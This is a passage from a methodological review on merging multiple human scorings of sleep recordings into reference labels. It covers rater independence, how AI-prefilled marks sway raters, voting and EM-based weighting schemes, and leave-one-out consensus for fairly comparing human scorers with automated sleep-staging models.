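Raters can discuss their disagreements after marking independently, but the study should save their original marks. Duggan and colleagues followed this order and hid the radiologists' identities during discussion so that a senior colleague's opinion would carry no extra weight.

Differences in equipment add disagreement unrelated to judgement. Without suggestions, the technologists in Holm and colleagues' study matched the reference on 85.7% of epochs from the standard recording and 81.0% from the home device. The difference was not statistically significant with 16 people, but a panel that mixed the two displays would risk building it into the reference. The researchers also decided against using an existing expert scoring as their reference, partly because the expert had used different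 software.

The rulebook version matters most for breathing events. One of the archives used for CAISR, with about 15,000 nights, followed the 4% definition of hypopnea, so Nasiri and colleagues had to use an automated method to add the events that the 3% definition would have included. A written protocol that names the edition of the manual and the hypopnea rule avoids this kind of correction.

### What a prefilled mark does to a rater

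Raters work faster when they correct the software's marks than when they score from nothing, and the ten Sleep Revolution scorers worked this way. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman measured the effect by having 12 technicians score five recordings per task by hand and, months later, score them again starting from automatic marks.

| Task | Kappa by hand | Kappa with prefilled marks | Median minutes by hand | Median minutes with prefilled marks |
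|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages | 0.76 | 0.80 | 32.6 | 24.5 |
| Breathing events | 0.55 | 0.66 | 23.8 | 14.6 |
| Arousals | 0.58 | 0.65 | 27.5 | 21.8 |
| Leg movements | 0.72 | 0.91 | 44.5 | 18.5 |

The higher agreement may be a sign of better quality, as the researchers believe, but a shared draft raises agreement even if the draft is wrong. The study had no separate reference for checking whether quality had improved.

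Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, show how far AI suggestions can shift raters' labels. They had 410 online workers tag excerpts from community conversations, many about vaccination, using a list of themes. Five people tagged each excerpt, some with suggestions from the language model GPT-4 and some without. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed. With suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. The share that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface had already highlighted the suggested labels. GPT-4's F1 score against the majority labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels had not changed. The suggestions did not make the workers faster.

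Holm and colleagues' experiment is more relevant here because it tested technologists rather than crowd workers, and scoring sleep is less subjective than tagging themes. On the standard recording, technologists matched the reference on 85.4% of epochs without suggestions, 90.8% with a correct suggestion and 82.1% with a wrong one. On the home device, which most of them had never scored before, the figures were 81.5%, 88.0% and 74.2%. Part of the drop with wrong suggestions probably comes from harder epochs, because the "wrong" suggestions include epochs on which the source scorer disagreed with the majority.

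Reviewers also catch some errors much more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The reviewers caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke a written rule for what counts. That last result is relevant to event scorers, who mostly apply written rules to ambiguous material. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it does not show how they would have done unaided. Reviewers also rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the right value each time. Scorers may likewise accept a misplaced arousal because adjusting it takes effort.

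Experience helps raters resist wrong AI suggestions, but not reliably. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans with a false mark, inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings dropped from 63% to 23%, while those of very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The second result rests on 30 readings per group, so it is weak evidence for letting senior raters see the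 AI's output.

Heavy editing does not prove that a rater is independent of the AI. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, annotators accepted only 24% of the AI's proposed segments unchanged. They moved the boundaries of 65% and relabelled half, but almost never deleted one. They may still have been working within the AI's division of the recording. In arousal scoring, a rater might similarly adjust every proposal but barely look at the stretches where the software proposed nothing.

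*Digital Registrar*, by contrast, found similar agreement between raters with and without an AI draft. Two pathologists filled in structured fields from cancer pathology reports by editing an AI draft, then redid 196 cases without it. Their agreement differed by 0.015 on average and did not change in 72 of 93 comparisons. Most of the answers are stated in the report text, which leaves less room for a draft to sway the raters. The pathologists may also have remembered some cases from the first round.

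A team that can't have raters score every night from scratch can repeat this check on a random subset of nights. The team should compare how far the raters' marks are from the AI's with and without the draft, because both raters can move towards the AI's marks while agreeing with each other as much as before.

### A panel of five and a crowd of thousands

The AASM's online test gives technologists 200 selected epochs a month to score. Tripathi and colleagues used 57 recordings from it to compare a panel of five experts assembled by the AASM, the test's users, three experienced technicians from one university-affiliated laboratory, and CAISR. An average of 6,818 users had scored each epoch, and their most common answer became the group's label. The table gives each scorer's kappa against the panel.

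| Task | Crowd | Three technicians, lowest to highest | CAISR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages | 0.88 | 0.57–0.80 | 0.70 |
| Arousals | 0.83 | 0.43–0.54 | 0.45 |
| Breathing events | 0.78 | 0.31–0.49 | 0.34 |
| Leg movements | 0.86 | 0.12–0.57 | 0.11 |

Tripathi and colleagues credit the "wisdom of the crowd", meaning that many people's pooled answers tend to be better than most individual ones. This is surely part of the explanation, since individual slips and habits nearly cancel out over thousands of votes.

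But the crowd is not independent of the panel. The AASM publishes the scoring manual, the panel's members helped develop it, and the test exists so that users can compare their answers with the panel's and adjust. Sleep centres use the test to meet accreditation requirements. A regular user has had months of practice at scoring like the panel's five members. The three technicians came from a single laboratory and normally followed a different rulebook for leg movements, which may be why their scores on that task were so low.

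The crowd's advantage therefore combines the effects of pooling and of training on the panel's own answers, and the data can't separate them. The researchers had only the crowd's and the panel's most common answers for each epoch, not the individual votes. With individual votes, they could directly compare users in their first month with users who have taken the test for years. If the newcomers' pooled answers matched the panel as well as the long-term users' did, training on the panel's answers would explain little of the crowd's agreement.

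The result is good evidence that thousands of people can learn to apply the manual as its authors do, at least on clean, selected epochs. That is useful for a study that defines correct scoring as the AASM's scoring. The result is much weaker evidence that the panel's marks are correct by any other standard, because the crowd would learn any convention or mistake of the panel's through the same training.

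## Merging several scorings into one reference

After several raters have independently scored a night of sleep, the researchers have to combine the raters' marks into one set of labels. For sleep stages, this mostly means counting votes, but arousal marks first have to be matched in time.

### Voting on sleep stages

The usual method gives each epoch the stage that most raters chose, which limits the effect of a single outlying opinion. Suppose five raters agree that a patient moves from N1 to N2, but place the change at epochs 40, 42, 43, 47 and 60. The merged record changes at epoch 43, the median, because three of the five raters have switched by then. The result would be the same if the last rater had switched at epoch 48 instead of 60.

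An even number of raters can produce ties. Without the rater who chose epoch 43, the remaining four split two against two on each epoch from 42 to 46, so the merging method needs a rule for breaking these five ties.

Guillot, Sauvet and colleagues (2019), in *Dreem Open Datasets*, proposed a tie rule that later studies still use. A tied epoch takes the label of the tied rater who agreed most with the others over that night. They published recordings of 25 healthy volunteers and 55 patients with sleep apnea, and five technologists from three sleep centres scored every night.

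Their measure of agreement is called soft-agreement. For each epoch, count how many of the other raters chose the same stage as rater j, and divide by the number who chose the most popular stage. Then average over all T epochs of the night:

soft-agreement of j = (1/T) × Σ (others who chose j's stage) / (others who chose the most popular stage)

If three of the other four raters chose N2 and one chose N1, a rater who chose N2 gets 1 for that epoch, one who chose N1 gets 1/3, and one who chose REM gets 0. If the other four split evenly between N1 and N2, either choice gets 1.

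Guillot and colleagues switched from ranking raters over the whole dataset to ranking them night by night, so that one patient's labels would not depend on which other patients were in the dataset. When calculating scores, they also weighted each epoch according to how many raters had voted for its final label, so contested epochs counted for less.

A weakness of the tie rule is that a scorer can rank first by doing well on easy epochs and then decide the hard ones, where they may be no better than anyone else. Soft-agreement is averaged over the whole night, about half of which is N2, while ties are most common in N1. Nikkonen and colleagues found that a scorer in the ten-person Sleep Revolution group matched the majority label on 91.7% of epochs when that label was REM, but on only 65.6% when it was N1.

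### Dropping a scorer from the Dreem data

Many researchers who use the Dreem recordings rely on the hypnogram (the night-long sequence of sleep stages) that comes with the data instead of merging the five scorings themselves. *Personalized Scorer Modeling* (Hoseini, Baseri and colleagues, 2026) compared this hypnogram with the five original scorings.

| | 25 healthy volunteers | 55 patients |
|---|---|---|
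| Epochs in the hypnograms | 24,662 | 53,233 |
| All five scorers agreed | 58.8% | 56.7% |
| Four agreed | 23.5% | 21.9% |
| Three agreed | 15.1% | 18.5% |
| No stage had three votes | 2.6% | 3.0% |

A majority vote among all five scorers would have settled about 97% of epochs without a tie. But the distributed hypnogram uses only four, because Guillot and colleagues dropped the scorer with the lowest overall soft-agreement in each dataset. They probably did this so that models would be compared with a consensus of four, as each scorer was. In the healthy group, the dropped scorer had a soft-agreement of 0.84, and the others ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. In the patient group, the lowest score was 0.87 and the next was 0.88, and the 0.87 is listed under different scorers in the two papers.

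With four voters, ties occurred in 7.3% of epochs in the healthy group and 9.9% in the patient group. Dropping a scorer to improve the consensus therefore roughly tripled the number of epochs decided by one person's label.

Dropping a scorer also overturned some majorities. In the patient group, at least three of the five scorers chose N3 for 5,597 epochs, but the distributed hypnogram has only 5,500 N3 epochs, so at least 97 epochs must have a label that only a minority of the five chose. Hoseini and colleagues' table therefore shows minus 97 N3 epochs without a three-vote majority. They attribute this to the dropped scorer. When that person was one of three who chose N3, the remaining four could tie, and the top-ranked scorer's different label was then used. These epochs are a small fraction of the data, but experts already differ a lot on N3.

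The merging rule also varies between studies. *AnySleep* (2025), which introduces a sleep-staging model, describes a vote among the four most reliable scorers of each recording, so the excluded scorer can change from night to night. Two papers can report results against "the Dreem consensus" but use slightly different labels. Keeping all five votes avoids most of this inconsistency.

Hoseini and colleagues suggest weighting scorers separately for each stage, since a scorer can be reliable on wake but not on N1. For each scorer, they trained a classifier to predict the scorer's labels from one EEG channel and the chin muscle signal. They used the classifier's pattern of errors to estimate how much each of the scorer's labels should count towards each possible stage, then added up the five scorers' contributions. Classifiers trained on the resulting labels reached 86.0% accuracy in the patient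 group, compared with 84.5% for the distributed hypnogram.

This result is weak evidence that the new labels are better. The researchers built the labels from what a classifier could predict from those two signals, then showed that classifiers could predict the labels from the same signals. A rater would lose influence for noticing something in the eye-movement channel. The F1 score for N1 in the patient group also fell, from 14% to 7%. Hoseini and colleagues acknowledge that their scorer profiles do not prove that one scorer is right and another wrong.

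### Matching arousal marks in time

Before anyone can vote on an arousal, the researchers must decide which marks refer to the same one. Kraft and colleagues had nine scorings of two part-nights, namely their eight participants' unaided marks and the clinic's own. All of them recorded only the onset of each arousal. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put all the onsets on one timeline and group them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points lying close together. Here it amounts to cutting the timeline wherever neighbouring marks are more than 9.664 seconds apart.
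2. If a rater has more than one mark in a cluster, keep only one.
3. Discard clusters with marks from fewer than two raters.
4. Estimate the probability that each remaining cluster is a real arousal. If it is at least 0.5, accept the event and place it at the mean of the marks.

Kraft and colleagues derived the 9.664-second gap from the data. They sorted the distances between neighbouring marks and looked for the point where the curve bends, which separates marks of the same event from marks of different ones. Different settings of the bend-finding method gave different gaps, and they picked a low one. The chosen gap is close to the ten seconds of sleep that the manual requires before an arousal.

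The gap limits the distance between neighbouring marks but not the length of a cluster. Suppose one rater marks two arousals 16 seconds apart, and another puts a single mark halfway between them. Neighbouring marks are then 8 seconds apart, so all three form one cluster, and step 2 deletes one of the first rater's arousals. Such chains are likely on a restless night with nine raters.

Kraft and colleagues checked this by repeating the grouping with agglomerative clustering, which merges nearby marks step by step up to a fixed limit, here based on the typical length of an arousal. They compared the two methods using the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means the groupings are identical and 0 means they are no more similar than chance. The index was 0.57 for all the marks but 0.90 for the accepted events, so most of the disagreement was over marks that the later steps would discard.

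Fleiss' kappa among the nine scorers was only 0.11, but this figure is not comparable with the 0.46 for the Sleep Revolution scorers. Kraft and colleagues calculated kappa over the clusters alone, which leaves out all the stretches where every scorer agreed that nothing had happened.

Scorings of breathing events are simpler to merge because raters mark each event's start and end, so researchers can compare the scorings second by second. For example, *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) evaluates breathing events per second but arousals and leg movements per event.

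### Estimating events and raters together

A cluster is more likely to be real if reliable raters marked it, but to know which raters are reliable, we would need to know which clusters are real. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records whose true entries are unknown. Their expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts with a guess about either the raters' reliability or the true entries, uses it to estimate the other, and alternates until the estimates stabilize.

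For events, each rater has a sensitivity s, the probability of marking a real event, and a specificity p, the probability of leaving a non-event unmarked. Let π be the share of clusters that are real. The expectation step calculates the probability P that a given cluster is real:

L = product over raters of: s if the rater marked the cluster, 1 − s if not

M = product over raters of: 1 − p if the rater marked the cluster, p if not

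P = πL / (πL + (1 − π)M)

L is the probability of seeing these votes if the event is real, and M is the probability of seeing them if it is not. The maximization step then updates the raters' figures and the share of real events:

s = (sum of P over the clusters the rater marked) / (sum of P over all clusters)

p = (sum of 1 − P over the clusters the rater left unmarked) / (sum of 1 − P over all clusters)

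π = average of P over all clusters

Suppose rater A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.7. Only A marks an event, and the prior odds are even (π = 0.5). Then

L = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

M = 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049

P = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.049) = 0.75

The weighted vote accepts an event that a two-to-one majority rejects. The other combinations of votes are also informative:

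| Who marked the event | Probability that it is real | Weighted vote | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.75 | accept | reject |
| A and B | 0.91 | accept | accept |
| B and C | 0.31 | reject | accept |
| B only | 0.11 | reject | reject |

The weighted vote follows A in every row, so the study used three raters but ended up with a single-expert reference. This is the right result if A is that much better, but a research team should notice when it happens.

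The result also depends on the prior. If fewer than about a quarter of the clusters are real, the probability that A's lone mark is real falls below 0.5 and the weighted vote rejects it. Kraft and colleagues' procedure discards that mark whatever the prior, because it requires at least two raters to have marked an event. This minimum also affects the weights. The estimation step excludes marks made by only one rater, so raters do not lose specificity for marking events that nobody else sees.

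The same method works for sleep stages if each rater has a table of error rates instead of two numbers. The table gives the probability that the rater assigns each label to an epoch of each true stage. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the general formula. The probability of stage k is proportional to π for that stage multiplied by each rater's probability of giving the label they gave if the true stage is k. With five stages, each rater has 20 independent error rates, and those for N1 are estimated from few epochs.

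Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, warn that with sparse data the EM algorithm often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1. If a rater's estimated specificity is exactly 1, then according to the model that rater never marks a non-event, so a single mark from them makes the event certain, whatever the other raters did. Pullin and colleagues' software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption about each rater, equivalent to about eight imaginary earlier ratings of which 60% were correct.

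### When the same votes count again at every round

The equations Kraft and colleagues published differ from the standard ones only in the prior. The standard method uses a single prior, π, for all clusters and re-estimates it in each round. Kraft and colleagues instead use each cluster's probability from the previous round as its prior.

That probability already includes the raters' votes, but the next round multiplies it by the same votes again, as if a second panel had voted identically. For the event that only A marked, with the raters' figures held fixed, the votes favour a real event by 0.144 to 0.049, or 2.94 to 1. The standard method gives a probability of 0.75 in every round as long as π stays at 0.5. The published version gives 0.75 in the first round, then 0.90, 0.96 and 0.99, without any new evidence.

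The published update also makes weak evidence look nearly certain. If the votes favour an event by only 1.1 to 1, its probability should be 0.52, but after 50 rounds of the update it is 0.99. The final probabilities therefore can't be used to measure how doubtful an event is. They also distort the raters' accuracy figures, because a rater who left the doubtful event unmarked is counted as having missed a nearly certain one.

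The starting values make early decisions hard to reverse. Kraft and colleagues start every rater at a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, so the first round is a majority vote among the nine scorers. A cluster with five marks gets a probability of 0.99, and one with four marks gets 0.01. The standard method would then reassess the four-mark cluster using the raters' updated sensitivities and specificities. In the published version, the cluster enters the second round with odds of 99 to 1 against it. Even if the updated values favoured it by 2.94 to 1 in each round, it would need five more rounds to pass 0.5, during which the algorithm would count it against the raters who had marked it.

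If the team's software follows the printed equations, rerunning the merge with one shared prior would show how many events change. Using a shared prior is a small correction that anyone who copies the procedure should make.

### Weights can reward a shared habit

Dawid and Skene's method estimates each rater's accuracy without the true labels, from how well that rater's marks fit the pattern in everyone's marks. It assumes that raters make their errors independently. If some raters tend to make the same errors, the method treats their agreement as accuracy.

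Suppose three of five raters come from one laboratory that leaves out arousals accompanying an apnea, while the other two follow the manual and mark them. Of 100 clusters, a majority vote accepts 60 and rejects 40. Twenty of the rejected clusters are real arousals that only the other two raters marked. The next step of the algorithm therefore counts at least 20 false marks for each of these two among the 40 supposed non-events, which gives them a specificity of about 0.5. The three colleagues appear excellent, with, say, 0.9 for both sensitivity and specificity.

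A simple majority vote makes the same 20 mistakes, but the damage ends there. The weights carry it over to other events. Take an ordinary arousal that both outsiders and one of the three colleagues mark, while the other two miss it. A majority vote accepts it, three to two. If the outsiders' sensitivity is 0.9, the weighted odds are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.9/0.5)² × (0.1/0.9)² = 0.36

which gives a probability of 0.26, so the weighted vote rejects it. The outsiders have lost influence over ordinary arousals because they were right about the ones with apneas.

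Something like this may have happened in the arousal study. The algorithm gave the most weight to scorers 1, 3 and 7. Kraft and colleagues take it as support for these weights that the same three show the highest agreement when the others are removed from the panel. But both analyses use the same marks, so they would match whether the three were accurate or merely scored alike. Scorers 3 and 7, the pair with the highest agreement, also mark more densely than most of the panel. Kraft and colleagues caution that their raters may not be independent.

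Using raters from different laboratories only reduces the problem, because some events are harder for everyone. All raters tend to miss the same faint arousals, and the basic model can't represent that. An extension called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also describes, gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β. The probability of a correct label is 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)). For a rater with an ability of 1, that is 95% on an item with an easiness of 3 and 55% on one with an easiness of 0.2. GLAD still can't detect a convention that most of the panel shares.

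The gain from weighting can also be small. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (Borovac, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2022) merged the outputs of three to ten seizure detectors for newborns, each trained on different patients, and compared the results with human experts' labels. Dawid and Skene's method performed best only when the individual detectors were nearly as good as one trained on all the data, and then by a small margin. When each detector was trained on few patients, an average with weights learned from separate labelled recordings performed best. These "raters" were software, and a study still building its reference usually has no separate labelled set for learning human raters' weights.

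### Settling disagreements by discussion

In adjudication, the raters discuss their disagreements or another expert settles them. It is the only one of these methods in which someone looks at the signal again. *Rethinking PPG-based Sleep Staging* (2026), a paper on staging sleep from an optical pulse sensor, used adjudication for 50 recordings. Three sleep physicians independently marked, to the second, when each sleep stage began. The researchers calculated how well the physicians agreed before resolving the differences of more than ten seconds.

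Calculating agreement before the raters resolve their differences is the right order, because resolving them makes the raters agree. The ten-second tolerance saves work but limits how precisely the reference can measure timing errors. The paper's automatic labels were off by 4.2 seconds on average, which is less than the difference the physicians were allowed to leave unresolved.

Discussion can correct a habit that a vote would preserve, provided the raters go back to the rulebook. A vote among the Boston technicians from the previous section would have kept their shared way of scoring leg movements. But in a discussion, the most senior or most confident person may prevail. Anonymous debate, as in the chest X-ray study, makes this less likely. A lone adjudicator poses a similar risk, because that person's habits decide all the hardest cases.

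Time limits how much a panel can discuss. In the Dreem data, at least one scorer dissented on about 41% of the healthy volunteers' epochs, or about 400 per night. At half a minute per epoch, a panel of five would need more than three hours to discuss each night, on top of the original scoring. But only about 25 epochs per night for the volunteers, and about 29 for the patients, had no stage with three votes. A panel could discuss these in a quarter of an hour.

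### Keeping the vote shares

Researchers can also keep the split in votes instead of choosing one stage per epoch. Fiorillo and colleagues give each stage the share of raters who voted for it, so an epoch with three votes for wake, one for N1 and one for N2 is labelled 0.6 wake, 0.2 N1 and 0.2 N2. A chart of these shares across the night is called a hypnodensity graph.

Vote shares preserve the minority scores that a majority vote discards. Anderer and colleagues show one epoch that seven of twelve experts scored as N2, four as N1 and one as wake. If 50 epochs in a row (25 minutes) were scored this way, a majority vote would give 25 minutes of N2 and no N1. The shares would give 14.6 minutes of N2, 8.3 of N1 and 2.1 of wake, which are also the averages of the twelve experts' totals. N1 often comes second in the vote, so majority voting tends to remove it.

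The example is realistic. On the same night, the twelve experts all agreed on only 6 of the 50 epochs around sleep onset. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* (Bakker, Ross and colleagues, 2022) describes a block of sleep that six of twelve technologists scored mostly as N3, four mostly as N2, and two as a mixture. Under a majority rule the block is N3, while recording shares gives about 0.6 for N3 and 0.4 for N2. Bakker and colleagues want hypnodensity to replace the single-stage record. Many of them, like most of Anderer's group, work for Philips, but the disagreement they describe appears in the human scorings.

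Training on vote shares also seems to help models. In Fiorillo and colleagues' experiments, mixing the shares into the training labels made the models' stage probabilities up to 6.4% more similar to the scorers' distribution. In an editorial on that work, *Exploiting labels from multiple experts in automated sleep scoring*, Nasiri, Ganglberger and colleagues (2023) agree that a simple majority vote wastes the information in disagreements.

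A share of 0.6 means that about 60% of similar raters would choose that stage. It does not mean that the stage has a 60% probability of being correct, because combining scorings does not reduce errors the raters have in common. Shares from small panels are also imprecise: for a true share of 0.6, the standard error is 0.22 with five raters and still 0.14 with twelve.

Some researchers take the opposite approach and keep only the stretches on which everyone agrees. Borovac and colleagues trained their seizure detectors this way, and left out contested segments when they evaluated the detectors segment by segment. This gives clean labels but removes the cases on which a clinician might want help. It would remove far too much in sleep staging, where all five Dreem scorers agreed on only 12% of the epochs whose final label was N1. The rule also becomes stricter with each added rater. Bakker and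 colleagues fitted a curve to three multi-scorer datasets and found that complete agreement falls roughly as 98% × n^(−0.44) for n scorers, so 24 scorers would all agree on fewer than a quarter of epochs.

### Which method fits which study

For sleep stages, a majority vote among an odd number of raters is enough for most studies. The vote should include every rater, even the one who agrees least with the others, and the panel can discuss the few epochs that have no majority. If the outcome is a total, such as minutes of N1, researchers should use the vote shares or average the raters' own totals, because the merged record undercounts any stage that tends to come second in the vote.

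The same caution applies to arousals per hour. Kraft and colleagues' merge produced 76 events, while the nine scorers had each marked 48 to 212, about 113 on average. Requiring agreement on each event therefore gave a count about a third below the scorers' average. Averaging the scorers' counts, as in the previous section, avoids the clustering.

Merging individual arousals requires clustering, and the minimum number of votes strongly affects how many arousals end up in the reference. Across the Sleep Revolution nights, requiring votes from at least two of the ten experts gives roughly 185 arousals per night, while requiring five gives about 100. The right threshold depends on whether missed or false events matter more for the study, and the researchers should set it before they see any participant's or model's results.

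Weighting raters by estimated reliability is worth trying when they come from different laboratories, have each scored hundreds of events, and include someone whose marks look careless. The scorer with 212 marks in Kraft and colleagues' study may be one such careless rater. Equal votes are safer with a small panel or one in which several raters trained together. If the weighted and unweighted references differ noticeably, someone should check the events that changed and whether the raters who gained influence have anything in common besides accuracy.

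## Comparing people and models with the consensus

A study can score people and models against its consensus. The people who most need scoring are often the raters who produced that consensus, because nobody else has marked the same nights. Each rater is then compared with labels that their own votes helped determine.

### A rater's own vote

Suppose three raters label each epoch "arousal" or "no arousal" by tossing a coin. Any two of them agree on 50% of epochs, but each agrees with the majority of the three on 75%, because a rater is outvoted only when both of the others choose the opposite label, which happens a quarter of the time. With nine raters, each agrees with the majority whenever at least four of the other eight make the same choice, which happens 64% of the time.

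Kappa does not remove this advantage, because it corrects for how often each label occurs and not for the rater's share in the vote.

| Coin-tossing raters in the consensus | Agreement with a consensus that includes one's own vote | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.38 |
| 9 | 64% | 0.27 |

Stephansen, Olesen and colleagues (2017), in *Neural network analysis of sleep stages enables efficient diagnosis of narcolepsy*, measured how much scorers' accuracy rises when the consensus includes their own vote. Six technicians staged the same 70 nights. Their average accuracy was 81.3% against the consensus of all six and 76.0% against the consensus of the other five. Each technician lost between five and six points when their own vote was excluded, so their ranking hardly changed, but their standing against the model did. The best technician reached 85.4% with their own vote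 included and 79.7% without it, while the model reached 84.3% against the consensus of the other five. The technician therefore appears about one point better than the model in the first case and almost five points worse in the second.

### Leaving one rater out

The remedy is a leave-one-out consensus. To score rater A, the researchers merge everyone's marks except A's and compare A's marks with the result. They repeat this for each of the other raters. Raters who mark by coin toss score 50% on this test, the correct result for guessing.

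In a study of AI assistance, the researchers should leave all of a participant's marks out of the consensus, then score that participant alone, the AI alone and the two together against this reduced consensus. Otherwise the benefit ratio shifts. In the earlier example, the person alone scores 0.60, the AI 0.80 and the team 0.75, for a ratio of 0.75. If the participant's unaided marks are in the reference and raise the unaided score to 0.66, the ratio falls to 0.09 / 0.14, or 0.64, although no one's marks have changed.

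Removing one rater's vote from an odd-numbered panel leaves an even number of votes, so ties become possible again. For researchers who plan to score their own raters against the consensus, six raters are therefore better than five.

Leaving out one person's vote also does not remove the votes of their colleagues, who tend to score alike. In one of the three datasets that Bakker and colleagues used, eight of the twelve scorers came from two centres. The two scorers in that panel who agreed most with each other had a kappa of 0.78, yet one of them had the second-lowest agreement with the consensus, at 0.64. When a panel has several raters per laboratory, leaving out the whole laboratory gives a more independent comparison.

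### The leftover difference

A smaller problem remains if each person is compared with the consensus of the other raters while the model is compared with the consensus of all of them. The consensus of all raters is steadier, so it is easier to agree with.

Suppose five raters and a model are each right on 80% of two-way questions, with independent errors. A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time, so the model agrees with it on

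0.8 × 0.942 + 0.2 × 0.058 = 76.5%

of questions. Each rater faces the other four. If a coin toss settles their ties, those four are right 89.6% of the time, and the rater agrees with them on

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8%

The model scores almost three points higher even though it is no better. To avoid this, researchers can score the model against each leave-one-out consensus in turn and average the results, so that the model and each person are compared with the same voters.

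### Which studies left the vote out

Stephansen and colleagues compared the model and the technicians with six leave-one-out consensuses. The model's accuracy ranged from 83.8% to 87.0% and averaged 85.4%, while the technicians averaged 76.0%. Including everyone's votes in the consensus would have given about 87% for the model and 81.3% for the technicians, understating the model's lead by more than three points.

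Bakker and colleagues used the same design for a newer system, Philips's Somnolyzer, on 95 recordings, including the 70 that Stephansen's group had used. On those 70, the software's kappa was 0.78 and the scorers' 0.69. On the other two datasets, the software's kappa was 0.74 and 0.75, and the scorers' was 0.67 on both.

Vallat and Walker (2021), in *An open-source, high-performance tool for automated sleep staging*, tested their program, YASA, on the Dreem recordings against the consensus of all five experts. They tested each expert against what they call an unbiased consensus, which usually means one without that expert's own vote. In healthy volunteers, YASA's median accuracy was 86.6%, four of the experts had 86.3% to 86.6%, and the fifth had 78.8%. The margins between YASA and those four experts are so narrow that the extra voter in its consensus could have decided whether it scored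 above or below them.

*SLEEPYLAND* (Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same recordings to test SOMNUS, a program that averages the output of many neural networks. Its kappa against the consensus was 0.89 for the healthy volunteers and 0.85 for the patients, while the experts averaged 0.80 and 0.77. The researchers state that they closely followed the protocol of Guillot and colleagues, which compares each scorer with the other four. The results are consistent with this, since each expert's F1 on the healthy volunteers, averaged over the five stages, is within 1.3 points of the figure that Vallat and Walker obtained against their unbiased consensus. Judging by the technicians above, including an expert's own vote in the consensus would have added several points.

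Kaneda, Ogaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations*, had four scorers from different institutions mark 27 nights of healthy sleep. They compared each scorer with the consensus of the other three, and the model with the consensus of the three most accurate scorers. The model's consensus was probably easier to match because it left out the weakest scorer. For sleep stages, only scorer 3's result is directly comparable with the model's. Scorer 3 was the least accurate, so both were compared with the same three people. Kappa was 0.859 for scorer 3 and 0.864 for the model.

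That study also held its model to a high standard. The scorers had trained on 25 of the 27 nights, reviewing disagreements with a lead scorer and rescoring the worst recordings up to about four times. They probably agree less on nights they have never discussed.

| Study | Each person faced | The model faced | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephansen and colleagues | other five | same groups of five | accuracy 76.0% | 85.4% |
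| Bakker and colleagues, 70 nights | other scorers | same groups | kappa 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Vallat and Walker, healthy | consensus without own vote | all five | accuracy 78.8–86.6% | 86.6% |
| Dei Rossi and colleagues, healthy | other four, if the protocol held | expert consensus | kappa 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Kaneda and colleagues, stages | other three | three most accurate | kappa 0.86–0.88 | 0.86 |

### Why a model can outscore every expert

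In several of these comparisons the software beats the average expert by a wide margin, and SOMNUS beat the best one. A simpler explanation than greater accuracy is that the software scores sleep more typically than individual experts do.

Suppose ten scorers' totals for N1 sleep on a given night average 40 minutes, with a standard deviation of 12. Two scorers picked at random typically differ by 12 × √2, or about 17 minutes, while a model that gives 40 typically differs from a scorer by only 12. The model therefore agrees with the scorers better than they agree with each other, and this would be true even if the correct total under the rulebook were 25 and all ten had learned to overcount N1 in the same way.

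On the 70 nights, Bakker and colleagues also found an average kappa of 0.62 between pairs of scorers and 0.69 between the software and individual scorers. SOMNUS had a kappa of 0.89 with the consensus of the five scorers for the healthy volunteers, but only 0.75 to 0.82 with each scorer individually. Dei Rossi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which came from many laboratories, so no single scorer's style dominated.

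Typical scoring is useful to a clinic that wants its reports to match those of other clinics. But comparing a model with the consensus cannot show whether the model has learned the scoring rules or the profession's average habits.

Whom the software has to match also affects how generous the comparison is. In a third version, Bakker and colleagues counted an epoch as correct if at least one of the eleven remaining scorers agreed. The software reached a kappa of 0.99 and the human scorers 0.96. Even for N1, where pairs of those scorers had a kappa of 0.32, the human figure rose to 0.94. Almost any defensible label passes such a test, so passing it is weak evidence of quality.

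In *Fully-automated sleep staging*, Strøm, Skjærbæk and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view and regard a model that beats human agreement as a warning of overfitting. Both views can be right because the references differ. A model that agrees with a single expert's record better than a colleague would has probably learned that expert's habits, whereas a model can beat human agreement with a consensus just by having fewer habits of its own.

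### How close in time counts as a match

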